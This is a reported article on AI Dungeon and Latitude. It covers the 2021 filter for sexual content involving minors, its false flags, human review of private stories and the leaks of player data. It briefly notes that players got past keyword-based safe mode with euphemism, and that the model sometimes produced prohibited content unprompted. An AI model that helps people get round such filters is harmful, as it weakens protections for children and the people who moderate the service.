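# Nick Walton, AI Dungeon and the moderation of AI-generated stories

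## Who is Nick Walton, and how did AI Dungeon come to depend on OpenAI?

Nick Walton created AI Dungeon, a text game in which a language model writes the story, and is chief executive of Latitude, the Utah company he co-founded to run it. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what text comes next. Walton built the first version as a student in 2019. By the summer of 2020 the game had more than a million players a month, and its best version ran on GPT-3, a model owned by another company, OpenAI. In April 2021, under pressure from OpenAI, Latitude began to filter stories for sexual content involving minors, and many players turned against the company. Latitude survived, and NFX's *How AI Is Rewriting Video Games w/ Nick Walton*, a podcast episode from one of its investors, presents Walton as the head of a firm with two products, AI Dungeon and the newer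 Voyage.

### The two versions of 2019

Walton studied at Brigham Young University (BYU) in Utah, where he switched from mechanical engineering to computer science. He did research in the university's Perception, Control, and Cognition Laboratory and interned at companies building self-driving cars. The idea for AI Dungeon came from Dungeons & Dragons, a tabletop game in which one participant, the dungeon master, describes an imaginary world and decides the results of the other players' actions. Walton had recently started playing it with his brothers, according to 50 Years of Text Games' *2019*, a history of AI Dungeon, and he wanted a program that could do the dungeon master's job.

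Walton made his first attempt at the game at a hackathon, a short programming event, in March 2019. The program used GPT-2, which OpenAI had announced on 14 February. TechBuzz News' *A Wizard, a Gamer, and a Robot Walk Into A Tavern* recounts that OpenAI held back the full model for fear of misuse, so Walton used a small version with 117 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Boing Boing's *AI Dungeon offers infinite, baffling adventures created with GPT-2* (2019) described how the game worked. Walton wrote the opening sentences and the action verbs by hand. After each choice, the game fed the model the opening, the last block of story and the last action, and the model produced the next block and a new list of actions, from which the player had to choose. Many of the options were nonsense, such as "You attack me with a slice of bread", which appears in a transcript printed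 in 50 Years of Text Games.

Accounts differ on when the public could first play. 50 Years of Text Games gives 15 April 2019 and quotes what Walton wrote when he released the project. Walton told Harris (2020), in *Creating the ever-improvising text adventures of AI Dungeon 2*, that he had released it "back in May" and that a couple of thousand people had played. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, dates the code repository to 3 April, which fits either account. April is somewhat more likely, because 50 Years of Text Games gives an exact day and quotes a text from the time, while Walton was recalling the month more than half a year later. But 50 Years of Text Games is not exact about that spring. It puts GPT-2's release in April, just before a hackathon that Walton places in March.

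In November 2019 OpenAI published the full GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters. Walton put it into the game and replaced the menu with a text box. "Any thing you can express in language can be your action," he wrote on the AI Dungeon (2019) blog. *AI Dungeon 2 is an “Infinite” Text-Based Adventure Game*, from mxdwn Games, quotes his explanation on his laboratory's blog that computing cost had constrained the first version. The new version came out on 5 December as AI Dungeon 2.

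### How the game produces a turn

1. The player types an action, for example "search for another book". The game rewrites it in the second person: "You search for another book."
2. The game adds this line to the end of a longer text, made up of the story's opening and the most recent turns. *here be dragons*, a newsletter item on the game, gives the number as the previous ten inputs; 50 Years of Text Games has the last eight pairs of input and response. Later versions also let players pin facts, which the game inserted every time.
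3. The model takes all this as one piece of text and predicts a next word, then the word after that, until it has a passage. A setting controls how random the choice of words is. Walton also added a penalty on words the model had already used, because GPT-2 tended to get stuck.
4. The game cuts off any unfinished sentence at the end and shows the rest to the player, who types the next action.

The penalty did not always work. Under the release announcement, one player posted a transcript in which the command "find wine" led to sentence after sentence about drinking more wine. Latitude later added buttons to undo, edit or regenerate a passage, so players could steer a story away from text they disliked.

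In older text adventures, programmers decide which verbs the game recognises, which objects exist and what each action does to each object, and nothing else can happen. GPT-2 has no such list and no record of a world. TechBuzz News quotes Alan Walton, Nick's brother, as saying that the model doesn't know that a rock thrown up must come down, only that people may have written so. The model calculates how likely a word is to follow the words before it, and it assigns a probability to text about an event that an older game would forbid, as it does to any other text. Players noticed this by launch week. In a thread from that week on the forum Tildes, *AI Dungeon 2*, one remarked that the model treated whatever a player typed as established fact, and another passed on the advice to write "attempt to" before an action to have any chance of failing.

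Any rule therefore has to come from outside the model. To detect when a player had finished a quest, Latitude trained a second model to pick out sentences in the story that sounded like success. A filter also works from outside the model. It is software that checks the player's input or the model's output once it has been written, and blocks or flags what it classifies as prohibited. It can make mistakes.

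The other way to change what a model writes is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of texts. Walton fine-tuned GPT-2 on stories he had copied from ChooseYourStory.com, a site where amateurs publish branching tales. According to his instructions in AI Dungeon's code repository, *AIDungeon2*, he first stored each story as a tree of actions and results. He then flattened the trees into one text file, with each action on its own line, followed by its result, and a marker at the start and end of each story. Training on that file, using a machine with eight high-end graphics processors, taught the model to follow a command with a consequence.

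The file held about 30 megabytes, while OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of web text. Because that original training set was more than a thousand times larger, the model could still produce many other kinds of text. 50 Years of Text Games describes players who had it imitate an interview with Gandhi instead of running a dungeon adventure. Some ChooseYourStory writers were upset to find their work in a public repository, and the contents of their stories became a separate issue in 2021.

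### The download bill and the founding of Latitude

Walton released AI Dungeon 2 through Google Colab, a free service for running code on Google's computers, so players needed no special hardware. But every new session copied the five-gigabyte model across the network, and Google charged the game's host for the transfer, which the BYU laboratory paid for. Tildes users, citing Walton's tweets, reported that this cost 30 to 40 cents per player and about $10,000 a day. Within days Walton took the game offline, and the AI Dungeon code page listed the model as "temporarily unavailable to download due to cost".

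Accounts of the bill's size differ. Walton told Harris in January 2020 that it had passed $20,000 within a few days. 50 Years of Text Games quotes him as saying that the laboratory grew nervous at $15,000 and prepared to shut things down at $30,000. The book puts the final total at $50,000 in three days. The two accounts are compatible if the bill passed $20,000 on its way to $50,000. At 30 to 40 cents each, $50,000 pays for roughly 125,000 to 167,000 downloads, which is believable for a game that drew 100,000 players in its first week and downloaded the model again for each session. So $50,000 is the better estimate of the total.

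Volunteers solved the immediate problem by setting up peer-to-peer sharing, in which people who already have a file pass it on to others. People with a strong enough graphics card could run the game at home, but Walton needed servers for everyone else and income to pay for them. He turned down an offer to return to Aurora Innovation, a self-driving car company, according to AI Business' *AI in tabletop games* (2021). He founded Latitude with Alan, who had helped build the systems to host the model. Nick became chief executive and Alan chief technology officer. The basic game stayed free, and subscriptions were meant to cover the computing costs.

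AI Dungeon grew quickly by all available counts. Utah Business reported more than a million players and six million stories after six weeks. Publishers Weekly reported in August 2020 that Latitude had raised $750,000 and hired its first employees before the pandemic. At the time of that report, Walton claimed over a million monthly users, and TechBuzz News gave two million later that year. Those numbers probably overstate the game's audience a little. OpenAI's website reported more than 20,000 players a day in 2021, and even if 20,000 different people played each day, that would make only 600,000 in a month.

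### The move to GPT-3

OpenAI released GPT-3 in mid-2020. It had 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as the full GPT-2, and OpenAI did not publish it for download. Customers used it through a paid API, which let them send text to OpenAI's computers and receive a continuation. A player's turn in AI Dungeon worked much as before, except that the third step, the prediction, now ran on OpenAI's computers.

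Latitude was an early user of GPT-3. In an announcement quoted in Mind Matters (2020), Walton wrote that after "several weeks of collaboration with OpenAI," the game was ready to run on a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on AI Dungeon data. Latitude called this model Dragon and sold access to it for $10 a month from about July 2020. It later moved free players to a smaller GPT-3 model, Griffin.

Players noticed the improvement. Walton told Publishers Weekly that during testing, players could tell when Latitude had switched them to GPT-3, and that many offered to pay for it. The AI researcher Janelle Shane had played the 2019 version as a goose, and when she tried again in July 2020, the game was much better at remembering that she had wings and a beak. In a post about Dragon on the AI Dungeon blog, Walton conceded that his first version "could almost never form a cohesive story". OpenAI also used AI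 Dungeon in its marketing as an example of what its technology could do.

Latitude gave up possession of its model when it moved from GPT-2 to GPT-3. Anyone with a copy of GPT-2 could keep using it without OpenAI's approval, as volunteers had done when they kept the game running from their own machines. Alan Walton told TechBuzz News that no consumer hardware could run GPT-3, and OpenAI had licensed the underlying model only to Microsoft. Latitude could use even the version adapted to AI Dungeon only through OpenAI's service. OpenAI could change its terms or end access, and because the stories passed through its systems, it could also examine them, as it did in 2021. Latitude could have gone back to GPT-2, but subscribers were paying for something much better. *OpenAI and Filters*, an unsigned Latitude help page for AI Dungeon, later described OpenAI as the company's "exclusive provider"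 of language models in that period.

For the first months, OpenAI did not make Latitude use its filters against profanity, hate speech and sexual content, which it required of most other customers. WIRED's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021), by Tom Simonite, reports this exemption but does not explain it. Latitude's help page suggests why the company valued it, describing the filters as "too restrictive" for an adventure game because they ruled out common subjects such as fantasy violence. The exemption made AI Dungeon one of the freest ways for the public to use GPT-3, but OpenAI could withdraw it.

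### Early warnings and safe mode

Trouble with sexual content began well before GPT-3. Some players sought it out and valued the game for it. WIRED found that others complained it appeared uninvited, for instance when a player tried to mount a dragon to travel and the story turned the scene sexual. Within days of the December 2019 launch, Walton acknowledged the problem on the game's Reddit forum. He wrote that players had sent him examples that left them "feeling deeply uncomfortable" and that the company was working on filtering technology. In the game's early months, more than a year before OpenAI demanded action, players also warned publicly that the model sometimes wrote children into sexual scenes. Latitude banned players when it learned they had used the game to produce such material.

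Latitude's main technical answer was safe mode, an optional setting that removed the model's suggestions if they contained certain words. It could not detect the same content phrased in other words. Some players told one another that safe mode improved the game's erotic writing, because the model fell back on analogy and euphemism. For a time in 2020, Latitude also tried a filter that replaced the word "rape" with "respect". By early 2021 safe mode was on by default, but players could switch it off. When a reporter for Utah Business did so in her first game, a story about a princess rescuing her kingdom soon turned graphic.

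Walton was more cautious about what the model might learn from its players. He told AI Business that Latitude was hesitant to train on live play because a hostile group could corrupt the model within a day. The interview seems to date from 2020, though the page is from October 2021. He also thought large publishers would avoid games like his because they had brands to protect, whereas Latitude was "the scrappy new thing" and people cared less what it did. That was a fair account of Latitude's position in 2020, but it left out OpenAI, which had a reputation to protect and whose model was writing the stories.

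Walton's fullest statement on moderation before the controversy came in February 2021, in an interview that Utah Business published after the April filter. He said the sexual content was "not something we expected". The developer of an ordinary game starts with nothing and programs each possibility, he explained, but with AI "you start out with everything possible" and must work out how to add constraints, which he called a challenging problem. Latitude was looking for ways to constrain the model, but Walton also defended the freedom to do anything as one of the game's strengths. The magazine reported that he had no intention of policing what went on in players' stories. He said the aim was less to clamp down than to "give users the ability to avoid types of content they don't want". That principle is workable when the model surprises a player, but it does not settle what Latitude should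 do when a player wants content that OpenAI objects to.

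## What happened when Latitude began filtering stories in April 2021?

In April 2021 OpenAI told Latitude that some AI Dungeon players were using OpenAI's model to write sexual stories about children, and asked Latitude to act immediately. OpenAI told WIRED that it had found the problem through a new monitoring system. On 26 April Latitude switched on a filter, which it called a test, without telling players.

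According to Utah Business, players noticed the filter when an error message, "The AI doesn't know what to say", began to appear in some sexual stories. They traded theories about censorship and privacy, and soon worked out that the message came up only in stories involving minors or animals. Symmetrical Data Security (2021), a blog that carried a security researcher's report on the game, dates the filter to Tuesday 27 April. The correct date is probably 26 April, because ActuIA quotes a post that Latitude published that Tuesday, which begins "Yesterday, we released a test system".

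Latitude wrote in the post that it wanted to stop people from using the game to create sexual material about minors. The ban covered suggestive as well as explicit content, including content about fantasy characters who only appeared to be minors. The game would still allow violence, profanity and sex between consenting adults. Latitude also admitted that it had given no warning and had surprised even community moderators, as Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* reported on 30 April.

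### The revolt

The post did not calm players. They filled AI Dungeon's Reddit forum with hostile memes, and many said they had cancelled their subscriptions. The game's rating on the Google Play store, once as high as 4.8, fell to 2.6. Some players were posting bad reviews to drag the rating down, so it reflects their anger more than the game's quality. On an unofficial server on Discord, a chat service, the argument grew so busy that the moderators effectively closed the server so they could sleep.

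Some players went looking for another game. NovelAI, a new company, promised to avoid Latitude's mistakes and used GPT-Neo, an open-source language model that OpenAI did not control. The Utah Business reporter watched NovelAI's Discord server grow from zero to more than 6,000 members in a few days, before the product had reached an early test version. Joining a chat server is free, so this does not mean that Latitude lost 6,000 subscribers. But the server had more than a quarter as many members as AI Dungeon had daily players, who numbered a little over 20,000.

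Utah Business also wrote that Latitude had stayed silent in the three weeks after its first post, which is not quite fair. Walton answered questions from Motherboard (Vice's technology section), a spokesperson answered questions from WIRED, and Latitude posted a clarification on Discord. But many players would have missed answers scattered across news articles and a chat server.

### Who acted first?

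Latitude later gave a different account of the filter's origins in an unsigned page on the AI Dungeon help site, marked 2023. The company wrote that in early 2021 it became aware of players publishing stories of this kind, and that it approached OpenAI itself. OpenAI then changed its content policy to prohibit them, a decision Latitude agreed with. Latitude then had to choose between building its own filter in a very short time and adopting OpenAI's, which also blocked sex and fantasy violence. It built its own, and wrote that "the risk of getting shut down was real."

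Both accounts could be true, since OpenAI was describing what players typed and Latitude was describing what players published. Latitude may have raised the published stories first, and OpenAI's monitoring may then have found similar text in private ones. Or OpenAI may already have been looking. AI Dungeon's *Taskup Data Incident*, another unsigned help page, says that OpenAI had a project to label examples of such text and used some AI Dungeon data for it without Latitude's knowledge. This gives some support to the idea that OpenAI was investigating on its own. But Latitude learned of the project only after 27 May 2021, so the page does not establish which company acted first in the spring.

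The accounts also differ on whether the rules changed. Utah Business reported that the stories violated OpenAI's existing terms of service, while Latitude wrote that OpenAI changed its policy to ban them. Neither account quotes dated messages between the companies or the policy before and after the reported change, either of which would settle both questions.

Latitude must have known about the general problem before early 2021, because its staff had already banned players for producing such material and players had been posting warnings since the game's early months. At most, it learned then that people were publishing the stories. The choice Latitude describes did not last long. By early May, an OpenAI spokesperson was telling WIRED that Latitude now had to use OpenAI's filtering technology. OpenAI controlled the model, so it could decide the outcome regardless of which company had raised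 the issue first.

### How the filter failed

Latitude later described its first attempt as "a simple filter solution" that was "poorly executed". Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* calls it a blocklist, meaning a list of words or phrases that the software looks for. The mistakes that players reported fit that description:

- One player could not mention an "8-year-old laptop" without setting off a warning.
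- Another was playing a mother, and the filter stopped the model from mentioning her children at all. It blocked her from hugging them goodbye before work.
- The same player had a story flagged just after using a swear word. The story was about a ballerina with a twisted ankle.
- A Reddit user quoted by TechSpot got a flag for asking about a "stupid green-jacket-wearing British boy".

Any reader can see that nothing sexual is happening to a child in these sentences, but software that matches words could flag them for containing an age or a word such as "child" or "boy", perhaps along with a second word that can be sexual in another context. TechSpot gives the laptop sentence as "I turn on my 8-year-old laptop", and "turn on" may have counted against it. This is a guess at the filter's rules based on what it flagged, but it would explain why ordinary family scenes, which are full of words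 for children, were so hard to write.

The filter, which had blocked a goodbye hug, also missed text it should have flagged. Vice found that some players had posted screenshots of such text, and one complained on Twitter that the model was still producing the prohibited content.

Even a much better filter would have produced many false positives, because nearly everything it checked was permitted. In a hypothetical example, players send 1,000,000 inputs, and 0.1% of them break the rule. A filter that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 900 inputs that break the rule and 9,990 that don't.

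| | Number of inputs | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break the rule | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |
| Permitted | 999,000 | 9,990 | 989,010 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,890 | 989,110 |

The filter correctly allows 99% of permitted inputs, but only 900 of its 10,890 flags are correct, or about one in twelve. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would still leave 999 false flags and 900 correct ones. The real rates in April 2021 are unknown, but a million inputs is realistic, since 20,000 players would send that many in a day if each took 50 turns.

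The same invented figures may help explain a disagreement about how bad the filter was. Screen Rant (2021), which looked at the game some time after the launch, thought that false flags "seem to be the exception", while Vice found many of them on Reddit. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of permitted inputs, a reviewer trying the game will mostly see it work. But a player who takes 50 turns has about a 40% chance of at least one false flag, assuming that each turn carries the same independent risk, and regular players would see them repeatedly. Latitude may also have improved the filter before Screen Rant tried it.

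### Human review and automatic bans

A false flag could lead Latitude to review a player's writing, which made it more serious than an error message alone. In its post of 27 April, Latitude wrote that it reviewed flagged content to improve the filter, enforce its policies and comply with the law. That content could come from unpublished stories, which players had shared with nobody.

Latitude explained on Discord that a moderator read the flagged input and stopped there if the flag looked wrong. If the flag looked right, the moderator "may look at the user's other stories" for signs of further prohibited use.

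Walton told Motherboard that human moderators looked at stories only in the "very few cases" that broke the terms of service, and that a Latitude developer then checked that "our automated systems are accurate". These statements are hard to reconcile, because nobody can tell whether a flag is accurate without reading the text, so the check has to include innocent stories. With the invented figures above, eleven of every twelve flagged inputs would be innocent. Spending a minute on each flagged input would take about 180 hours, more than Latitude's 20 employees at the time could work in an eight-hour day. Walton may well have been right that staff read few stories, but then many flagged inputs went unread.

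Latitude later admitted that the first version of its filters also banned players automatically, and that some of those bans were mistakes. Automatic bans save a small company from reviewing a long queue of flags, but they also remove the step at which a person might notice that a flagged story is harmless, such as one about a laptop.

Latitude's explanation for human review changed. In April 2021 it gave the three reasons above. On its later help page, it wrote that it had been "required to manually moderate player stories" to comply with OpenAI's policy. It also apologized to the players affected and conceded that they were right to call the practice an invasion of privacy. Latitude ended human review in August 2021.

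### Bans for words that players had not written

Players discovered what Latitude calls "unsafe data" in the texts it had used to fine-tune the game's AI model. Latitude removed the material and trained a new model, but then found that OpenAI's base model, which it had adapted, also contained unsafe data. Latitude could not retrain the base model, so the game kept producing prohibited text, and players were sometimes banned for it.

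The game's design made this more likely, because text that the model writes in one turn becomes part of the input for the next. An anonymous commenter on Techdirt claimed that players who sent the model's own words back to it were banned automatically. The comment is weak evidence, but it agrees with what Latitude admitted.

Latitude has not said which texts in its fine-tuning data were unsafe. They may have been among the amateur stories that Walton copied from ChooseYourStory.com in 2019. According to 50 Years of Text Games, writers on that site noticed that their characters' names appeared suspiciously often in AI Dungeon stories. This shows that their work influenced the model's output, but it does not prove that the prohibited content came from the same place.

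Latitude's claim about the base model has better independent support. OpenAI had trained the model on huge amounts of text from the web, some of it unpleasant. Suchin Gururangan, a researcher at the University of Washington, told WIRED that it is "really hard to know how these models are going to behave in the wild". He had contributed to a study that prompted five language models, some of them OpenAI's, with text from the web and found that all five could produce toxic text. Gururangan was an outside researcher, though some later summaries present him as speaking for Latitude.

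The training data also weakens the simplest version of OpenAI's account, in which players caused the stories by typing certain words. Many players did, but others reported that harmless scenes with child characters turned sexual unprompted. A filter that punished the account holder could not distinguish between the two groups.

### The arguments over the filter

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a statement to WIRED, "Content moderation decisions are difficult in some cases, but not this one." The ban itself had wide support. The players who spoke to Motherboard accepted that Latitude had a duty to moderate, and Futurism called the extra caution "more than justifiable" given what some people had been doing with the game. OpenAI also had a reason to care about unpublished stories that the maker of a word processor would not have, because its own model was writing the text on computers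 it controlled.

People who agreed on what to prohibit could still disagree about how many innocent stories a company may block or read to enforce the prohibition, and most of the argument was about that. A smaller group of critics questioned the purpose of the prohibition. One asked on Twitter how filtering fiction would "actually protect any real person".

Walton defended the policy but told Motherboard that the flags on the mother and the ballerina were mistakes. Latitude was working on the filter and on a way for players to report false positives, and he said that when the company made mistakes, "we will own them and work to fix them". He attributed the dispute to a "tension between user freedom and community safety" that he said every technology company faced. That phrase fits published stories better than unpublished ones, because it is not obvious whose safety is at stake when only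 the author can see a story. His defence of the policy was a marked change from February, when he had no intention of policing players' stories.

Players objected mainly to Latitude reading their private stories. Mimi, who claimed to have written more than a million words with the game, told WIRED that players understood why Latitude would police what was publicly visible, but felt betrayed that it would "scan and manually access and read private fictional literary content". The security researcher whose report appeared on Symmetrical Data Security had accessed stored stories through a flaw in the game and estimated that about a third were sexually explicit. The researcher argued that players now had to consider whether each input was appropriate, and warned that anyone who stole the stories could use them for blackmail.

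Other players worried about where the filtering would stop. On the first day of the test, a Discord user called Wolfe wrote that a ban on underage content might be acceptable to almost everyone, and that the problem was "the creeping nature of such censorship". The filtering soon widened. Latitude had promised on 27 April to leave adult content and violence alone, but within about a week OpenAI was requiring it to use filters that, by Latitude's own account, blocked both. Players were subject to these filters until Latitude reached a new agreement with OpenAI in August.

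The hardest objection to answer came from people who used the game as a kind of therapy. One man told Motherboard that he explored sexual fantasies there because his wife did not share them and he would not be unfaithful to her. A more accurate filter would have solved most of his problem, since his stories involved no children, but it would not have helped CabbieCat, a survivor of child sexual abuse who used AI Dungeon to work through the experience and valued being able to pause or edit a scene. CabbieCat's stories might contain exactly the content the filter was meant to catch, so it would be right to flag them, and a stranger would then read them. CabbieCat compared the news to "suddenly revealing there was a hidden camera in the bedroom all along", and did not feel that Latitude had made the changes to protect people like them.

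## How were players' private stories exposed in 2021, and how did Latitude respond?

People outside Latitude obtained unpublished AI Dungeon stories twice in the spring of 2021. In April a security researcher copied several hundred thousand of them through a flaw in the game, which Latitude could fix because it was in the company's own systems. In May a contractor labelling text for OpenAI posted about 100 excerpts on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Those excerpts came from text that had already passed to OpenAI, and Latitude did not know who was reading it. Latitude's *2021 API Vulnerability*, an unsigned help page, says people often mistake the two incidents for a single leak.

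### The flaw in AI Dungeon's API

On a player's phone or browser, AI Dungeon fetches stories from Latitude's servers through its own API, which is separate from OpenAI's. On 18 April 2021 a researcher using the name AetherDevSecOps found that several of the API's functions returned a story's full text even if its author had never published it. According to his report, reposted as *Leak in AI Dungeon made all stories publicly accessible* (2021), he could make about 1,000 requests a minute. In a few hours he collected all 343,000 adventures (the game's term for single playthroughs) that players had begun from 15 to 18 April. He told Latitude on 19 April.

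The flaw put many more stories at risk, including adventures from as far back as December 2019. AetherDevSecOps estimated that the game held about 50 million adventures. At 1,000 a minute, one person would have needed about five weeks to copy them all. He said Latitude had no reasonable limit on requests and no alarm for unusual traffic, so someone might have been able to do it. Latitude wrote that, to its knowledge, only the researcher had used the flaw.

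Latitude says that he accessed its systems between 15 and 19 April, but he says that he found the flaw on the 18th and finished collecting on the 19th. He is probably right, because Latitude's dates match the period in which players created the stories he took. Latitude may have mistaken the dates of the stories for the dates of his access.

Latitude fixed the vulnerability by switching off half a dozen functions, so for a time players could not vote, comment or save some kinds of content. Typed feedback also stopped working, and players got no warning that their messages had not arrived. Feedback was still broken when AetherDevSecOps published his report on about 28 April, the same week the new filter started to flag harmless stories.

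He went public because a flaw he had reported before had come back after Latitude fixed it. "I am using this report as leverage," he wrote, hoping that pressure from players would make the company take security more seriously. The report seems to have had some effect. Latitude told him it would schedule more security tests, and its later notice to players listed wider automated testing, a full audit and an outside assessment.

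His method is harder to defend than his motive, because he could have proved that the flaw existed with a few private stories from a second account of his own. Copying 343,000 stories showed how sensitive they were, which a small test would not have done, but it also gave a stranger access to other people's private writing. He said that he had deleted all the stories, though his statement is Latitude's only evidence of this. He also said that he had released only counts of short phrases that appeared in at least ten adventures.

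Players waited nearly six months for an official notice, a delay Latitude attributed to an extensive review of which data belonged to which users. Gizmodo Australia (2021) reported that the exposed data included unpublished text, usernames and invitation codes for multiplayer games, but no passwords or email addresses. The usernames matter most because a thief could have used them to connect a sexual story to a person.

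The company later admitted that it "took too long to disclose the incident", and wrote that the researcher had published his findings as a result. That does not match his own explanation, which was that the flaw had returned. He published nine days after reporting it, which is not long for a small company to investigate a breach. The company's silence over the following months, when anyone could read his report, is much harder to excuse.

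### What the word count could and could not measure

Before counting, AetherDevSecOps removed multiplayer games, copied adventures and everything the model had written. He also dropped the opening prompts, so popular ones would not skew the results, and kept at most five adventures per player. That left 188,000 adventures containing 3.9 million actions typed by players.

He then searched the actions for words that were or could be sexual. He counted an adventure as explicit if it contained a word that he thought people used only in a sexual sense. He counted it as "not safe for work" (NSFW) if it contained either an explicit word or one that could be sexual or innocent. By this count, 31.4% of the adventures were explicit and 46.3%, including the explicit ones, were NSFW. These percentages came from his word list, not from the game's NSFW setting, although Vice's report that about half of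 the stories were "marked as NSFW" sounds as though players had applied the label.

These figures are rough. One listed word in any typed action was enough to classify a whole adventure, and adventures in the sample averaged about 21 typed actions, so a long quest with a single crude joke could count the same as erotica. AetherDevSecOps called his percentages lower bounds because his word list was incomplete, but some matches must have been insults or jokes, so the true share could be higher or lower.

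The sample also ran only from a Thursday to a Sunday, and people may write different stories at weekends or in other months. He wrote that almost half of the "userbase" was involved with such stories, but he had counted adventures rather than players. Players who write erotica may start more adventures than others, and each player could contribute up to five adventures to the sample.

Above all, the count was based on sexual vocabulary, regardless of the characters' ages, so it does not show how many stories were illegal or contained the content that OpenAI had told Latitude to stop. It classed stories about consenting adults, which Latitude allowed, as explicit, and it could have missed prohibited stories written in euphemisms. People would have had to read the stories to find out how many broke the rule. OpenAI was having people do that kind of reading the same spring.

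### The Taskup incident

Latitude learned of the excerpts on 4chan on 27 May 2021 and traced them to Taskup, a company it had never used. It then asked OpenAI about them. According to AI Dungeon's help page on the incident, OpenAI replied that the firm it paid to label data had been using Taskup, and that a single Taskup contractor was responsible. The contractor was working on OpenAI's project to identify sexual content involving children. According to Latitude, OpenAI had shared AI Dungeon data for this project without Latitude's knowledge or permission. OpenAI told Latitude that it had stopped sending samples to the labelling firm.

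OpenAI does not appear to have published its own account, so the public version comes from Latitude, which had an interest in showing that the fault lay elsewhere. Whether OpenAI needed permission would depend on the contract between the companies, which Latitude does not quote. The general arrangement is believable, though. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar one, in which OpenAI built a moderation system from real customer text labelled by outside workers.

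Markov and colleagues wrote that they masked any potential personal information in the text they selected. But the Taskup contractor claimed to have details that could identify an AI Dungeon player. Latitude thought the player might have typed real names and places into a story. If so, either OpenAI was not yet masking such details in 2021 or it failed to mask some. The contractor may also have been bluffing, since the details never appeared in public.

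Latitude delayed telling players about this incident too. Latitude said its lawyers had advised it to finish reporting to every jurisdiction covered by the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, before speaking publicly. It later called that wait unnecessary and stopped working with those lawyers. It also said that OpenAI, whose supplier had leaked the stories, had to approve all of Latitude's communications at the time, and that approval was slow.

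### Who could read a private story

An unpublished story could pass through five sets of hands in the spring of 2021.

| Where the text was | Why it was there | Who could read it |
|---|---|---|
| The player's device | The player was writing it | The player |
| Latitude's servers | To save the story and prepare the next turn | Latitude's staff, and anyone exploiting the API flaw before the April fix |
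| OpenAI's servers | To generate the next passage | OpenAI's monitoring software and, presumably, some of its staff |
| OpenAI's labelling firm | To label examples of prohibited text | Probably some of the firm's staff |
| Taskup | To do labelling work for that firm | At least the contractor who posted the excerpts |

Most stories probably never reached the last two rows, because OpenAI sent only samples, but neither players nor Latitude could know which ones did. Making a story private kept it from other players but did not control what OpenAI or its suppliers did with the text.

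OpenAI has since tightened its rules. It does not train its models on text sent through the API after 1 March 2023 unless the customer agrees. By default, it keeps the logs it uses to detect abuse for up to 30 days, but approved customers can have their text left out of them. However, Maginative's *OpenAI Clarifies its Data Privacy Practices for API Users* reported that authorised employees and specialised outside contractors, bound by confidentiality, could still see API data when investigating abuse.

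According to Latitude's *Managing content safety in AI Dungeon*, the company later began sending the model's output to another company, the content-safety firm Hive, for scoring. Latitude says that Hive deletes the text immediately and that nobody there looks at it.

### Latitude's remedies

Latitude ended human review in August 2021. It says it now demands stronger data protection from its technology suppliers, encrypts stories, and collects data to improve its models only anonymously and from players who opt in.

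Latitude made the storage of model requests opt-in after another exposure. On 15 August 2022 intruders changed images on the game's website and gained access to a backup of old requests to the model. Latitude's *Unauthorized Access of S3 Buckets on August 15, 2022* describes the stolen portion as 54 minutes of players' inputs and the model's replies from December 2021, labelled with anonymous user numbers rather than usernames. This time Latitude told players as soon as it learned of the intrusion, and Walton answered questions on Discord. Players objected mainly that Latitude had stored the requests at all. Latitude deleted the backup logs and stopped keeping new ones without a player's consent. This is probably the most dependable of its remedies, because intruders cannot steal text that the company has not kept.

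The kind of encryption Latitude uses would probably not have prevented either incident in 2021. Latitude's *How does AI Dungeon encrypt player data?* explains that the company keeps the keys on its servers and must decrypt a story before sending it to a language model. A thief who copied only the encrypted files could not read them. But in April the servers themselves were sending stories to outsiders, and a server that decrypts a story for its author can also decrypt it for someone else if it fails to check who is making the request. The Taskup contractor was reading text that had already left Latitude in readable form.

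Some services keep the key on the player's device instead. Latitude considers the extra security "minimal", since the model needs readable text either way, and says thousands of players would have permanently lost their stories after forgetting a password. Forgotten passwords are a strong objection, but the security argument is weaker because the model needs only the story being played. Most of the 50 million adventures exposed in April must have been in storage, where player-held keys would have protected them. After the 2022 intrusion, Latitude said it would consider offering such keys as an option.

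Latitude's *What’s the difference between Published, Unlisted, and Private Visibility?* also tells players that "even Latitude staff cannot see" private content, though a company that holds the keys could presumably decrypt a story. Latitude's *Does the team behind AI Dungeon read my unpublished content?*, a page from 2026, is more precise. It says staff read players' inputs only with permission, for support, or when a player includes the current prompt in feedback on the AI.

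### The cost of finding prohibited text

OpenAI's labelling project had a legitimate purpose, because a filter trained on many labelled examples should make fewer mistakes than one that matches words. But people have to label the examples, and prohibited text is rare. In a random sample from OpenAI's customers, Markov and colleagues found sexual content involving minors in 0.24% of texts. At that rate, people would have to read about 417,000 texts to find 1,000 examples.

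OpenAI reduced the reading by having software select texts that looked suspicious or were hard for it to classify. This raised the share of prohibited examples to 2.42%, which cuts the number of texts to read to about 41,000. It also raised the share of sexual content of every kind to about 26%, compared with 1.5% in the random texts. Labellers therefore saw roughly ten sexual texts for each one involving minors. In a game like AI Dungeon, most of those ten could be private stories that the rules allowed, and players would mind a stranger reading those most.

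Artificial examples can replace some of this reading. Markov and colleagues scored their system on how well it separated prohibited text from the rest, with 1 as a perfect score. For sexual content involving minors, a version trained on public text scored 0.59. Adding artificial examples raised the score to 0.78, and adding 60,000 labelled samples of customers' text raised it to 0.91. More than half of the improvement came without anyone reading customers' text for training, although the researchers still needed labelled customer text to measure it.

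According to Latitude's *How does content moderation work?*, no one now reviews cases where the company's filter stops the model in an unpublished story. This avoids the kind of human review that angered players in 2021, but it means Latitude depends largely on players to report the filter's mistakes.

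## How did Latitude change its moderation and its model providers?

Latitude made its enforcement stricter before relaxing it. On 28 May 2021, a month after introducing the first filter, it began automatically suspending "the 5% of users who most frequently violate our content policies", according to the game's change log, *Product Updates* (2023). A first suspension lasted 24 hours and later ones seven days, and human moderators reviewed them all. Latitude did not say whether it ranked players by their number of flags or by the share of their turns that set off the filter. If it counted flags, it would have suspended many of its most active players, because players who take more turns accumulate more false positives.

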